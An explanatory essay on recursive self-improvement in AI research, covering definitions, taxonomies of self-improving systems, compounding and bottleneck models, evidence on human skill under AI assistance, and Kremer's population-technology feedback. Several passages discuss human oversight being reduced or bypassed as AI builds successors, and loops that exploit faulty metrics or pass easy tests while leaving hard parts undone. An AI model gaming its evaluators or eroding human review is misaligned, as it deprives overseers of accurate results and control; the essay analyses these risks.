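# Whether People Remain Part of the Loop as AI Systems Improve Themselves

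## What recursive self-improvement is and what it means to be in the loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves the systems that build AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. The idea was mostly theoretical for decades, but it now also describes everyday work at AI companies, where AI models write code and run experiments to develop their successors. The German weekly Der Spiegel (2026) reported that developers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already use AI to write more than 80 percent of the code for their AI systems. If that share keeps rising and AI takes over the rest of the job too, what will be left for the people who used to do it, and will they improve along with the machines?

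### From one program to a whole laboratory

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument behind recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

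In Good's argument, people do none of the improving, and their one remaining job is control. The argument starts from a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, but the loop that exists in 2026 began with systems that were worse than their builders at much of the work and took over pieces of it one at a time. Good's argument leaves out the period when people and AI build the next AI together, which may be long or short.

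The name came later. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defined recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task. In 2008, he used the term specifically for a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. The strictest version of this idea is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

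Most people now use the term more loosely, to mean AI doing AI research across a whole organisation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case as systems "capable of fully building their own successors". Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats recursive self-improvement as a property of an entire research and development system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computing hardware and the procedures for testing new models.

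How fast recursive self-improvement might proceed, and whether people have a role in it, depends on which meaning of the term is used. In the older sense, a program reads, understands and edits its own code. A present-day language model can't do this in the same way, because its abilities sit in billions of numerical weights that neither the model nor its makers can read as a programmer reads code. An AI that works on AI therefore does roughly what a human researcher does, curating training data, tuning settings, running trials and keeping what scores well. The result is usually a different, later model. Yudkowsky expected the older kind of self-improvement to accelerate very quickly once it began. That forecast doesn't automatically apply to a laboratory, where each round has to wait for training runs and experiments, and often for people. The older kind also has no role for people, since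 one program does everything.

The term has since been applied to much smaller loops. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, describes software agents that improve their own prompts, tools and memory without changing the underlying model. Someone who announces "recursive self-improvement" might mean agents like these or a company whose models train their replacements.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is when the term covers so many things. In every such loop, Salvaggio argues, an automatic signal stands in for human judgment on a particular task, and the improvement is only as good as that signal. A model that gets better at code, where a test can mark the answer right or wrong, is not necessarily getting better at the other things its own development requires. AI agents that work in parallel are typically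 copies of one trained model, so Salvaggio also worries that a loop made only of them could amplify what is already there until it turns to noise, like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker.

Salvaggio cites as evidence an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but not yet published. The agents didn't see the papers. They designed and ran their own studies, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at responding to feedback and at abandoning an approach that had plainly failed.

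This counts against a sealed loop with nobody to redirect it, at least with the models of that summer. It counts less against the loops that companies run, because people intervene in them and experiments add information that no model supplied. In both cases, it is still unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. If it is one model, very little of what happens in 2026 is self-improvement. If it is a company with its staff, data and machines, companies were improving themselves long before they had AI to help. The wider definition is more useful for asking about people, because the narrower one excludes them before anyone has looked at what they do.

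### One turn of the loop

Turing Post, an AI newsletter, describes research as a cycle in which someone proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, validates the result, learns from it and chooses what to try next.

Suppose a laboratory's coding model gives up too early on long programming tasks. Somebody has to set the goal by deciding that this problem deserves effort ahead of a hundred others. The next step is to propose a change. The laboratory trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. At present the model earns a reward only if its finished program passes every test. The proposed change is to give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

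Building the change means rewriting the code that computes the reward and making sure it works with the surrounding code. To test the change, the laboratory trains two small models that differ only in the reward, using the same data and computing power (compute) for each, and tests both on 100 tasks that neither has seen. Say the model with the old reward completes 40 and the model with partial credit completes 46.

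A person or another program then has to judge whether that is an improvement. On 100 tasks, chance alone often produces a gap of six, so a careful evaluator requires more tasks and repeated runs. A gain that survives these checks may still be worthless. The model may have learned to pass the easy tests while leaving the hard part undone, and most of the tests may be easy. The evaluator also has to find out whether a trick that helps a small model will help a large one, which is expensive.

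If the change passes, the laboratory uses it in training the next full-size model, then uses that model for research, where it may propose the next change to the reward. This last step makes the process recursive. If the laboratory sold the new model to customers but never used it for research, its product would improve, but the gain would not feed back into research.

A person or an AI can do any of these steps, or they can do one together. An AI might write the reward code in minutes, and a person might then spend a week deciding whether to believe the result.

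### Working in the loop, gaining from it and controlling it

People can relate to this loop in three ways, which they often confuse in everyday talk about humans and AI. They take part in the loop if their work in it affects how good the next system is. They are improved by the loop if it makes them more capable. They have authority over the loop if they can stop it, redirect it or refuse what it produces.

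Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a retired chemist might write worked solutions to chemistry problems for a company that sells training data. The chemist would be taking part, because the solutions would make the next model better at chemistry. But the chemist would learn nothing from writing out material they already knew, and nobody would ask for their consent before the model went on sale.

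A teenager who learns algebra from an AI tutor is improved by the loop. The teenager has done nothing for the next model and has no say over it. (This is true only as long as the company does not train on the conversations. If it does, the teenager takes part too, probably without knowing it.)

A government minister with the legal power to block a model's release has authority, even if the minister has never seen training code and the model has not made the minister more capable. Blocking the release does not make the model better or worse.

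A senior researcher at an AI company may well stand in all three relations at once, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse. Work and authority are hardest to tell apart at the judging step. A reviewer who rejects bad changes is doing work in the loop, because this makes the next model better, and also has authority, because they can veto a change.

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person has to approve something before it goes ahead, not that a person does the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gives typical definitions. A system is "human-in-the-loop" when a person reviews each change, and "human-on-the-loop" when an automatic signal, such as a test suite, does the scoring while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. All three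 labels are based on who validates the improvement. A laboratory could therefore keep a human in the loop in this sense while AI did all the other work, whether or not that human was learning anything.

### Two axes and five levels

Those labels are one axis of the scheme Chen and colleagues used in July 2026 to sort 1,250 research papers from 2024 to 2026. The other axis is what the system improves.

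| What the system improves | How | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | It revises its answers, adapts its weights to the task at hand, or rewrites its own prompts, tools and memory | 393 |
| The model itself, through training | It generates data, rewards or teaching signals that update its weights | 340 |
| Its evaluator | It designs or strengthens whatever decides what counts as better | 318 |
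| The research process | It proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and discovers algorithms | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The partial-credit experiment would fall in the bottom row if an AI had thought of it and carried it out.

Nearly all the papers sit in the middle of the other axis, where a machine scores and people audit. This is likely because many systems work towards a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an exact answer, so nobody needs to score each attempt by hand. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports such targets for 69 percent of 45 self-improving systems it covers.

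The most important distinction for Chen and colleagues is between "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement. An AI that tunes the reward while the 100 test tasks stay fixed is doing the bounded kind. If it also rewrites the test tasks, the process becomes open-ended, since a rising score might then mean only that the tasks got easier.

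Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these counts come from a sample of published research, which includes the leading companies' practices only where the companies choose to publish them. The most automated loops could be missing altogether. Both axes also take the objective as given, so neither records whether the goal is still worth pursuing. The scheme has no row for people. Everything in the left-hand column is part of an AI system or of the research around it, so a loop that made its human researchers much better at their jobs would look the same as one that made them worse.

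"Loop closure" needs some care too, because the phrase has a second meaning. For Chen and colleagues a loop is more closed the less people review it. Burtsev uses "operational closure" for the share of a potential gain that gets through the whole development process and comes back as faster research. In symbols,

$$g = \chi a,$$

where $a$ is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing downstream got in the way, $\chi$ is the share that gets through, between 0 and 1, and $g$ is the gain the laboratory actually realises. A team whose members quickly check and adopt good ideas from AI can have a high $\chi$ with people involved everywhere. A fully automatic system whose ideas keep failing their tests has a low one. So a loop can be closed in Burtsev's sense and wide open in the other, or the reverse.

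Self-improving AI can also be classified by which decisions people have handed over to it. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues, does this with five levels. The paper is by 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels. At Level 1, the AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, people hand over the decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release. At Level 5, the AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

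Duan and colleagues placed 491 existing papers on this ladder, with 75.4 percent at the bottom two levels and 5.9 percent at Level 5, the top. A paper can qualify for Level 5 if it lets an AI alter its own method of improvement in some limited setting. Nobody has yet shown gains of that kind continuing from one generation of models to the next.

Even at Level 5, as The Rundown AI notes, people can set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, grant or withhold computing resources and veto a release. The ladder measures how much of the work has passed from people to AI, not how much authority people keep. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an openly published model for mathematics and search, also rates the AI in its research on a five-level scale. On that scale, the AI reaches the top level only when it identifies the research objectives too. A system working towards goals that people had set could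 therefore be at Level 5 on Duan and colleagues' scale but no higher than Level 4 on the *ZGCM-1* scale.

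## The claim that improvement concentrates in what takes part in the loop

If the loop made people better at research as fast as it improves AI, they could hand over a good deal of the work and still keep up. The concentration claim implies that they won't keep up. It holds that a self-improving loop mainly improves the processes that take part in it, and people change too slowly to gain much even when they do take part. The argument has four steps:

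1. The loop changes some components of AI development and leaves others as they were.
2. A gain in a component compounds only if it helps to produce the next gain.
3. Human abilities change slowly, and the loop does little to alter them.
4. So the gap between what machines contribute and what people contribute grows.

This is a reconstruction. The steps come from different authors, most of whom were arguing about something else.

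Yudkowsky comes closest to making the whole argument, although he was writing about how fast AI would improve, not what would become of the people working on it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a dispute that he and the economist Robin Hanson conducted on a blog in late 2008. In it, Yudkowsky states the premise about people, that a runaway process of improvement can't pass through human brains at first because they "are not modifiable until the AI is already superintelligent". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) extends this to all of history. People used the gains from farming and science to do more farming and science, but they couldn't use them to get larger brains or faster neurons. An AI can use its gains to get more hardware or better algorithms for its own thinking.

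The best source for the premise that the loop changes only some components is *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI that helps to build AI. It gives six examples of how the feedback could run. AI could develop better tools for making chips, design better chips, make training faster, make training produce a more capable model, adjust its own weights, or rewrite the software around it. None of the six examples includes people. The paper also predicts that the loop will speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond, all of which depend heavily on people.

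Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion already contained the conclusion. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reaches a similar one about work. Piper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the development of better AI, with people eventually reduced to reading experimental results and reviewing reports. But Piper's evidence is the companies' plans, which don't depend on human abilities staying the same. A company could replace researchers who were getting better every year, as long as AI was getting better faster or cost less.

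### Spent and reinvested returns

Much of the argument rests on the word "compounds". Yudkowsky explains it in the debate by comparing two equations:

$$y = mt \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = my.$$

In the first case, an investment pays a constant amount $m$ each year and the owner spends it, so the total return $y$ rises in a straight line. In the second case, the owner reinvests every payment. The yearly return is then proportional to everything accumulated so far, so the total grows exponentially as $y = y_0e^{mt}$, where $y_0$ is the starting sum and $m$ is now an interest rate.

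A loop that compounds may look much like one that doesn't for quite a while. If someone with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent keeps the interest as cash, they have $150,000 after ten years. If they buy more bonds with the interest as it arrives, they have about $165,000. After fifty years, the totals are $350,000 and about $1.2 million.

A single investment doesn't compound unless its returns are reinvested. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, his 2008 essay from the same debate, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and thinks this is what everyone means by compound interest. The friend now earns $100,500 a year, so their total earnings grow slightly faster, but still in a straight line until they start repeatedly reinvesting the payments.

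In this picture, human researchers are the salary that buys the first bonds. The salary may provide most of the income for years, but it doesn't rise because the bonds do. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* makes the same point about a time when people did almost all the thinking that went into better AI. Better AI then contributed only weakly to further progress, because it did so little of the work on its successor.

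Yudkowsky also tests whether a gain compounds by asking whether adding to the stock from outside changes its rate of growth. His example is the chip maker Intel. If Intel's engineers had been given computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could use the machines but not copy them, he guesses that chips would have doubled in power about every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. But if the engineers had themselves been software running on Intel's chips, chips six doublings ahead would have made them work 64 times as fast.

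The first half of this was only a guess, and a reader objected that engineers could not simulate a new chip on old computers at all. If the reader was right, Intel's engineers gained more from their tools than Yudkowsky allowed. But the test is still useful because it doesn't rely on the shape of a growth curve, which is poor evidence of feedback. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a weblog, quotes Anthropic on "compute multipliers", improvements that let the company get more out of the same computing power. Anthropic writes that these improvements stack. Suppose its researchers found one 10 percent multiplier a month, with no help from the earlier ones. Efficiency would still grow exponentially, rising almost tenfold in two years, without any feedback. Feedback would begin if, as Anthropic expects, Claude came to find the multipliers itself and so found more of them each month.

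Whether progress is exponential can depend on the units used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

### What a widening gap means for people

Suppose a machine and a person each start with an ability of 1. The machine's ability doubles every round, while the person's stays at 1. How much the person matters after ten rounds depends on how the two abilities combine.

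| Round | Machine | Person | Output if contributions add | Person's share of that output | Output if it equals the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 33 | 1/33 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,025 | 1/1,025 | 1 |

When a person and an AI system work on separate pieces, such as when both write practice problems for the next model, their contributions add. If both start with an output of 1 and only the AI's output doubles each round, then after ten rounds the person supplies less than a tenth of a percent of the total. Total output would drop from 1,025 to 1,024 if the person stopped working, and rise to 1,026 if the person became twice as productive.

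When every piece of work has to pass through both a machine and a person, output equals what the weaker of the two can handle. Suppose the machine proposes changes to the training code and a person has to check each one before anybody can use it. If the person can check only one change a day, a machine that proposes 1,024 a day is no more useful than one that proposes a single change. Output would double if the person could check twice as many changes, and it would fall to zero if the person stopped checking.

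The machine's abilities and the person's are the same in both cases, and only the machine improves, yet the person is negligible in one case and indispensable in the other. The four-step argument has premises about abilities and a conclusion about contributions, so it also needs a premise about how contributions combine. If they add, the fact that machines improve and people don't implies that people hardly matter, but if work has to pass through people, the same fact implies the opposite. Most real research lies somewhere between these extremes.

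People can also make results worse than the AI would achieve alone, in which case they are neither a small addition nor a necessary step. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a paper on how firms should train workers as AI improves, cites a meta-analysis in which people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger partner. It also cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself.

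The table also rests on the assumption that the machine doubles each round regardless of what the pair produces. In an actual loop, each round's output improves the machine for the next round. Suppose each round adds its output to the machine's ability. If output is the sum of the two contributions, the machine reaches 2,047 after ten rounds. If output equals the weaker contribution, the machine gains only 1 per round and reaches 11. In the second case the machine still pulls ahead of the person, but far more slowly, because the person limits the output and therefore the improvement.

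Being indispensable in this way doesn't make a reviewer's position secure. Yudkowsky points out that people who invest for growth will try to get around any obstacle that lowers the return. A reviewer who wastes 1,023 parts in 1,024 of a machine's ability lowers the return greatly, so a laboratory would have strong reason to look for a way to do without the check.

### Whether the gains reach people

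The loop can make people more capable without directly altering their brains. A better tutor might get a student to the point of doing research sooner. A new drug might let an experienced scientist work for another five years. Better software helps nearly everyone who uses a computer. If such spillovers are large, the loop changes more than its own machinery, and human abilities may not be so static.

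In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected gains to spread widely. In Yudkowsky's summary of his position, which Yudkowsky warns may be wrong, many specialised AI systems would trade with one another and with the rest of the economy. The benefits would flow to suppliers and trading partners, including existing people and companies, although these might make up a shrinking part of the new economy. This conflicts with the idea of a loop that improves only itself, but the gap could still grow, since people can become better off every year while their share shrinks.

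A spillover into income or health also differs from one into skill, which people would need to keep contributing. Recent evidence on skill is mixed and a little discouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, AI has repeatedly raised people's performance while they were using it and left their later unaided ability flat or lower. The result varies a good deal with the design of the interaction.

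*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) tested this with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help, and the researchers varied the cost of each request. When requests cost less, people made more of them. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, and their scores with the AI overstated what they could then do without it. People who put in more independent effort while the AI was available improved more. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with. Wu and colleagues partly address this by estimating each person's starting ability separately from the later change. An experiment with puzzles also can't show how years of working with AI affect a scientist.

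Some evidence points the other way. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) cites studies in which AI helped people learn, particularly by giving them personalised examples. It also cites classroom trials in which students learned less because they had too little hands-on practice. The most likely explanation for the difference is whether the student or the AI does the thinking. An AI that shows a student one worked example and then lets them try the next problem themselves might build skill, but one that gives them the answer probably won't.

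None of this shows that AI is eroding human skill across society, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* doesn't argue that it is. It argues that the data on AI adoption mostly record how people use the skills they already have. It is much harder to see whether the next generation is acquiring those skills. A laboratory could face the same problem. Its senior researchers learned their work before AI could do much of it, so their good results with AI are weak evidence of how capable their successors will be.

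The help may also go mostly to people who are far from the frontier. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, AI assistance appears to be most useful to less experienced workers, so it narrows the gaps between people more than the gap between the best people and the best machines. The same paper explains why employers might let skills decline. When a worker performs below the level of the AI, giving that worker the job lowers output today, even though the worker would learn by doing it. A laboratory in a hurry for its next model will be tempted to give the job to the AI. So human abilities may change slowly partly because of how brains work and partly because employers don't want to lose output while people practice.

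One could object that this argument draws the line around a person in the wrong place. A commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* made this objection in 2008, arguing that culture and machines repeatedly educate and augment human intelligence, with cumulative results. If a researcher and their AI assistant count as one worker, that worker improves whenever the assistant does. This fairly describes uplift, meaning how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. But it makes the premise about human abilities false by definition, without removing the worry behind it. If the assistant supplies nearly all of the pair's improvement, a laboratory will eventually ask what the researcher adds.

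A gain in human skill compounds only if the person uses it to improve the next AI, and if that AI then improves people again. Most spillovers fail the first condition, because most people who learn something from an AI never work on one. For those who do, the problem is how long each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip round a feedback loop its "generation time" and argues that this matters as much as the size of each gain. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and is 20 percent more capable than the last, while a six-year training programme makes a researcher twice as good. The programme produces a much larger gain per round, but over those six years the model goes through twelve rounds and becomes nearly nine times as capable.

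Other writers also expect a ceiling. The entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk since the 2000s, describes human progress as self-improvement that isn't recursive. People pass on knowledge and infrastructure, but each newcomer has the same kind of brain as earlier people and has to learn what they knew. The entry argues that a new discovery would eventually require more knowledge than anyone could acquire. Better tutoring would raise that ceiling but not remove it.

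### Machine gains that run out

The premise about compounding is that a gain compounds *only if* it helps to produce the next one. This does not imply that every such gain leads to another. A component can take part in improving itself and still stop improving, usually because it can change only some of the things that determine its performance.

Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine code. If it compiles its own source code, the new compiler does the same job perhaps 50 percent faster. But the new compiler applies the same optimisations and has no way to improve them, so running it on its own source a second time gains nothing. EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb, got a little further. According to Yudkowsky, the revised rules worked noticeably better and produced a few more revisions before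 the process stopped.

A recent case looks more impressive but has a similar limit. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, which lets an AI agent edit the code that trains a small language model and keep the changes that help. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent kept about 20 of the roughly 700 changes it tried, and that these cut the time needed to train the model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11 percent. The changes also worked on a model twice as deep. These are real gains in AI training, but they improved the small model and not the agent doing the research. For the gains to compound, somebody would have to use them in training the next agent.

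What happens when the researchers do get better along with the research? *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works through a standard model from economics, in which

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is how efficiently AI uses computing power, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive the labour is. The exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The number $\beta$, greater than 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If $L$ is a fixed number of people, $A$ appears on the right only with an exponent below 1, and efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential. (It can do better if the number of researchers keeps growing.)

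Now let AI do the research. The amount of labour then depends on how efficiently AI runs, so $L = CA$, where $C$ is the computing power available, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

The exponent of $A$ has gone up by $\lambda$ only because the labour now benefits from the gains it produces. This is a simple case of the concentration claim. If $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent with a fixed number of people is 0.5, and efficiency eventually grows like the square of time. With AI researchers the exponent is 1.25, and efficiency grows faster than exponentially even with no added computing power.

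But if ideas get harder to find twice as quickly, so that $\beta = 1$, the exponent is 0 with people and 0.75 with AI. AI researchers still do better than people, but each doubling takes longer than the last. *The AI explosion might never happen* calls this outcome a "software fizzle". Doublings get faster only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and the equation doesn't determine whether it is. The model also leaves out any gain in AI's intelligence, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, so it may understate what a real loop could do.

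A fizzle would limit the gap as well as the speed. Suppose the machine in the worked example doubles in the first round, gains 50 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third, with the percentage continuing to halve each round. Its ability never reaches 5, and if contributions add, the person's share never falls below 17 percent. The claim that the gap *keeps* growing therefore depends on the machine's gains not shrinking like this, and people who want to know their future share of the work have as much reason to look at $\beta$ as at their own skills.

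Improvement may also be uneven within the AI. If Salvaggio is right that progress on automatically marked tasks doesn't carry over to everything else AI research requires, the loop will fail to improve some of the AI's abilities, just as it fails to improve people, and those abilities could limit the whole system.

Incentives also favor this concentration. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that the best engineers will work on the abilities most useful for further AI research, and that for a year or two the models on sale will do much worse at unrelated tasks than they could. Automation would then reach teachers and novelists late and rather suddenly. This is a forecast, and abilities developed for research may well prove useful elsewhere. But it adds to the concentration claim a reason based on where people choose to put their effort, which doesn't depend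 on any fact about brains.

### A fixed evaluator and a power station

Some components are hard to fit into the claim because they take part in the loop without being improved by it. An evaluator, for example, determines which changes survive, but laboratories often keep it fixed on purpose, as with the 100 test tasks in the partial-credit experiment.

A fixed evaluator becomes less useful as the rest of the loop improves. Once the models complete 99 of the 100 tasks, the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. Any flaw in the test also remains while the models get better at finding flaws. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that a loop with a faulty metric will exploit the fault every time. Some evaluators avoid most of these problems. A proof checker, which tests each step of a mathematical argument against fixed rules, works equally well however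 capable the prover is. Human reviewers usually have the same problems as the 100 tasks, because they change little from one round to the next and see a smaller fraction of what matters as the work gets harder. People can therefore be central to the loop and still improve very little through it.

A power station is an input to the loop, since no model can train without electricity, but it doesn't take part in the loop in the sense used here because it doesn't propose changes, test them or judge the results. This fits the claim, because better AI doesn't lead to better turbines unless somebody uses AI to work on them, and a company that wants a better model within months has quicker ways to get one.

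The loop can still increase the number of power stations without improving them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a cycle in which revenue from AI buys more chips, which make AI better and bring in more revenue. Some of that revenue would have to pay for electricity. A thousand new stations built to last year's design would change the world enormously, even though none of them would be an improvement. The concentration claim is about quality, so it doesn't cover this kind of growth. But a component can become more important simply because the loop needs more of it. The same could happen to people, if a laboratory with more promising results than its staff can check hires more staff of the same ability.

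## Population and knowledge as loops that ran through people

For most of history, better technology mainly led to more people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) described a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. Those who expect AI to accelerate its own development often treat this loop as a precedent. One difference from the loop in AI laboratories is that every step of the earlier loop ran through people.

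### Why each doubling came sooner

The loop works because many people can use an idea at once. A loaf of bread feeds one family, but a better plough costs the same to invent whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. Economists call such things nonrival. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large comes up with twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. Kremer's model therefore makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population:

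$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = rP.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $P$ is the population and $r$ is the research productivity of one person.

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. The amount of land is fixed, so output is $AP^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then $AP^{\alpha-1}$. When technology improves, income rises and the population grows, until there are so many people that income falls back to its old level. For income to end up where it started, population has to grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if $\alpha$ is two-thirds. Combining the two halves gives

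$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{r}{1-\alpha}P, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = kP^2,$$

with $k = r/(1-\alpha)$.

If the right-hand side were $kP$, growth would be exponential and every doubling would take the same time. The extra $P$ is there because a larger population also improves technology faster. The easiest way to see its effect is to follow $1/P$, which falls by the same amount every year:

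$$\frac{1}{P(t)} = \frac{1}{P_0} - kt.$$

The population doubles when $1/P$ has fallen by half, which takes $1/(2kP_0)$ years. The next doubling starts from $2P_0$ and takes $1/(4kP_0)$ years, half as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

No real population can do this, so some part of the loop has to fail before the date when the equation gives an infinite population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* (1960) fitted nearly the same curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and put that date at Friday, 13 November 2026. Its curve gives more than 40 billion people for 2023, when the actual number was about 8 billion.

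### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first checked whether population grew faster when there were more people, using estimates from one million BC to 1990. The yearly growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to the number of people, this relationship would not have appeared. The raw figures also show growth speeding up. World population slightly more than doubled between 1500 and 1800, from 425 million to 900 million. It took 120 years to double again, by 1920, and then only 50 years to double once more, by 1970.

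A steepening curve is weak evidence of feedback by itself, as with the compute multipliers that Anthropic stacks. Kremer's second test instead compares inhabited regions that were cut off from one another around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas. The regions presumably began with similar technology, and a larger region could hold more people, so the model predicts that larger regions would have more advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

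| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The population of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer calculates that the four surviving regions' ranking by technology would match their ranking by size by chance only one time in 24.

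That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the regions differed in much more than size. For example, a bigger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the numbers only roughly. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World, it predicts about a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts.

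The Tasmanian case is still informative because Tasmanians once made bone tools and then lost the skill. Without writing, a technique lasts only as long as somebody remembers it, so a small population has trouble both producing ideas and keeping them.

### Doubts about ten thousand years of acceleration

Nobody counted most of the people in these data. For the years from 10,000 BC to 1900, Kremer relied on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls most of the atlas's figures for the period before 1500 little more than guesses. The atlas gives a population for medieval Germany, though McEvedy and Jones acknowledge that there is almost no evidence for one. It gives Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 by saying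 that it fit an exponential curve better.

Kremer anticipated part of this problem and argued that it would work against the model, since fitting the past to an exponential would hide any acceleration. That is a fair reply about smoothing, but McEvedy and Jones also inferred populations from how many people they thought an economy could support, so the data may have a link between technology and population built in.

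*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concludes that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration since farming began. He also concludes that the model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before the Industrial Revolution.

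Energy is another possible cause. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) finds that the $kP^2$ pattern fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000, and attributes it to industry and fossil fuels. Yakovenko's best fit for earlier millennia also has a $P^2$ term, but it is only about a quarter as strong. This isn't independent support for Kremer, because the early data come from a database that draws on the same atlas. The effects of coal and ideas are also hard to separate, since coal did little for industry until people had invented engines that could burn it.

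Kremer has defenders. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that throwing out the worst data increases uncertainty but doesn't favour separate jumps, which need more parameters to fit the same history. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, a period with better data. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, David Roodman, who has built a statistical model of long-run growth, estimates that the feedback is weaker than Kremer's but still makes growth faster than exponential, with each doubling of world output taking about two-thirds as long as the one before. But when Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, it underestimated the size of the economy in 1820, and he accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes.

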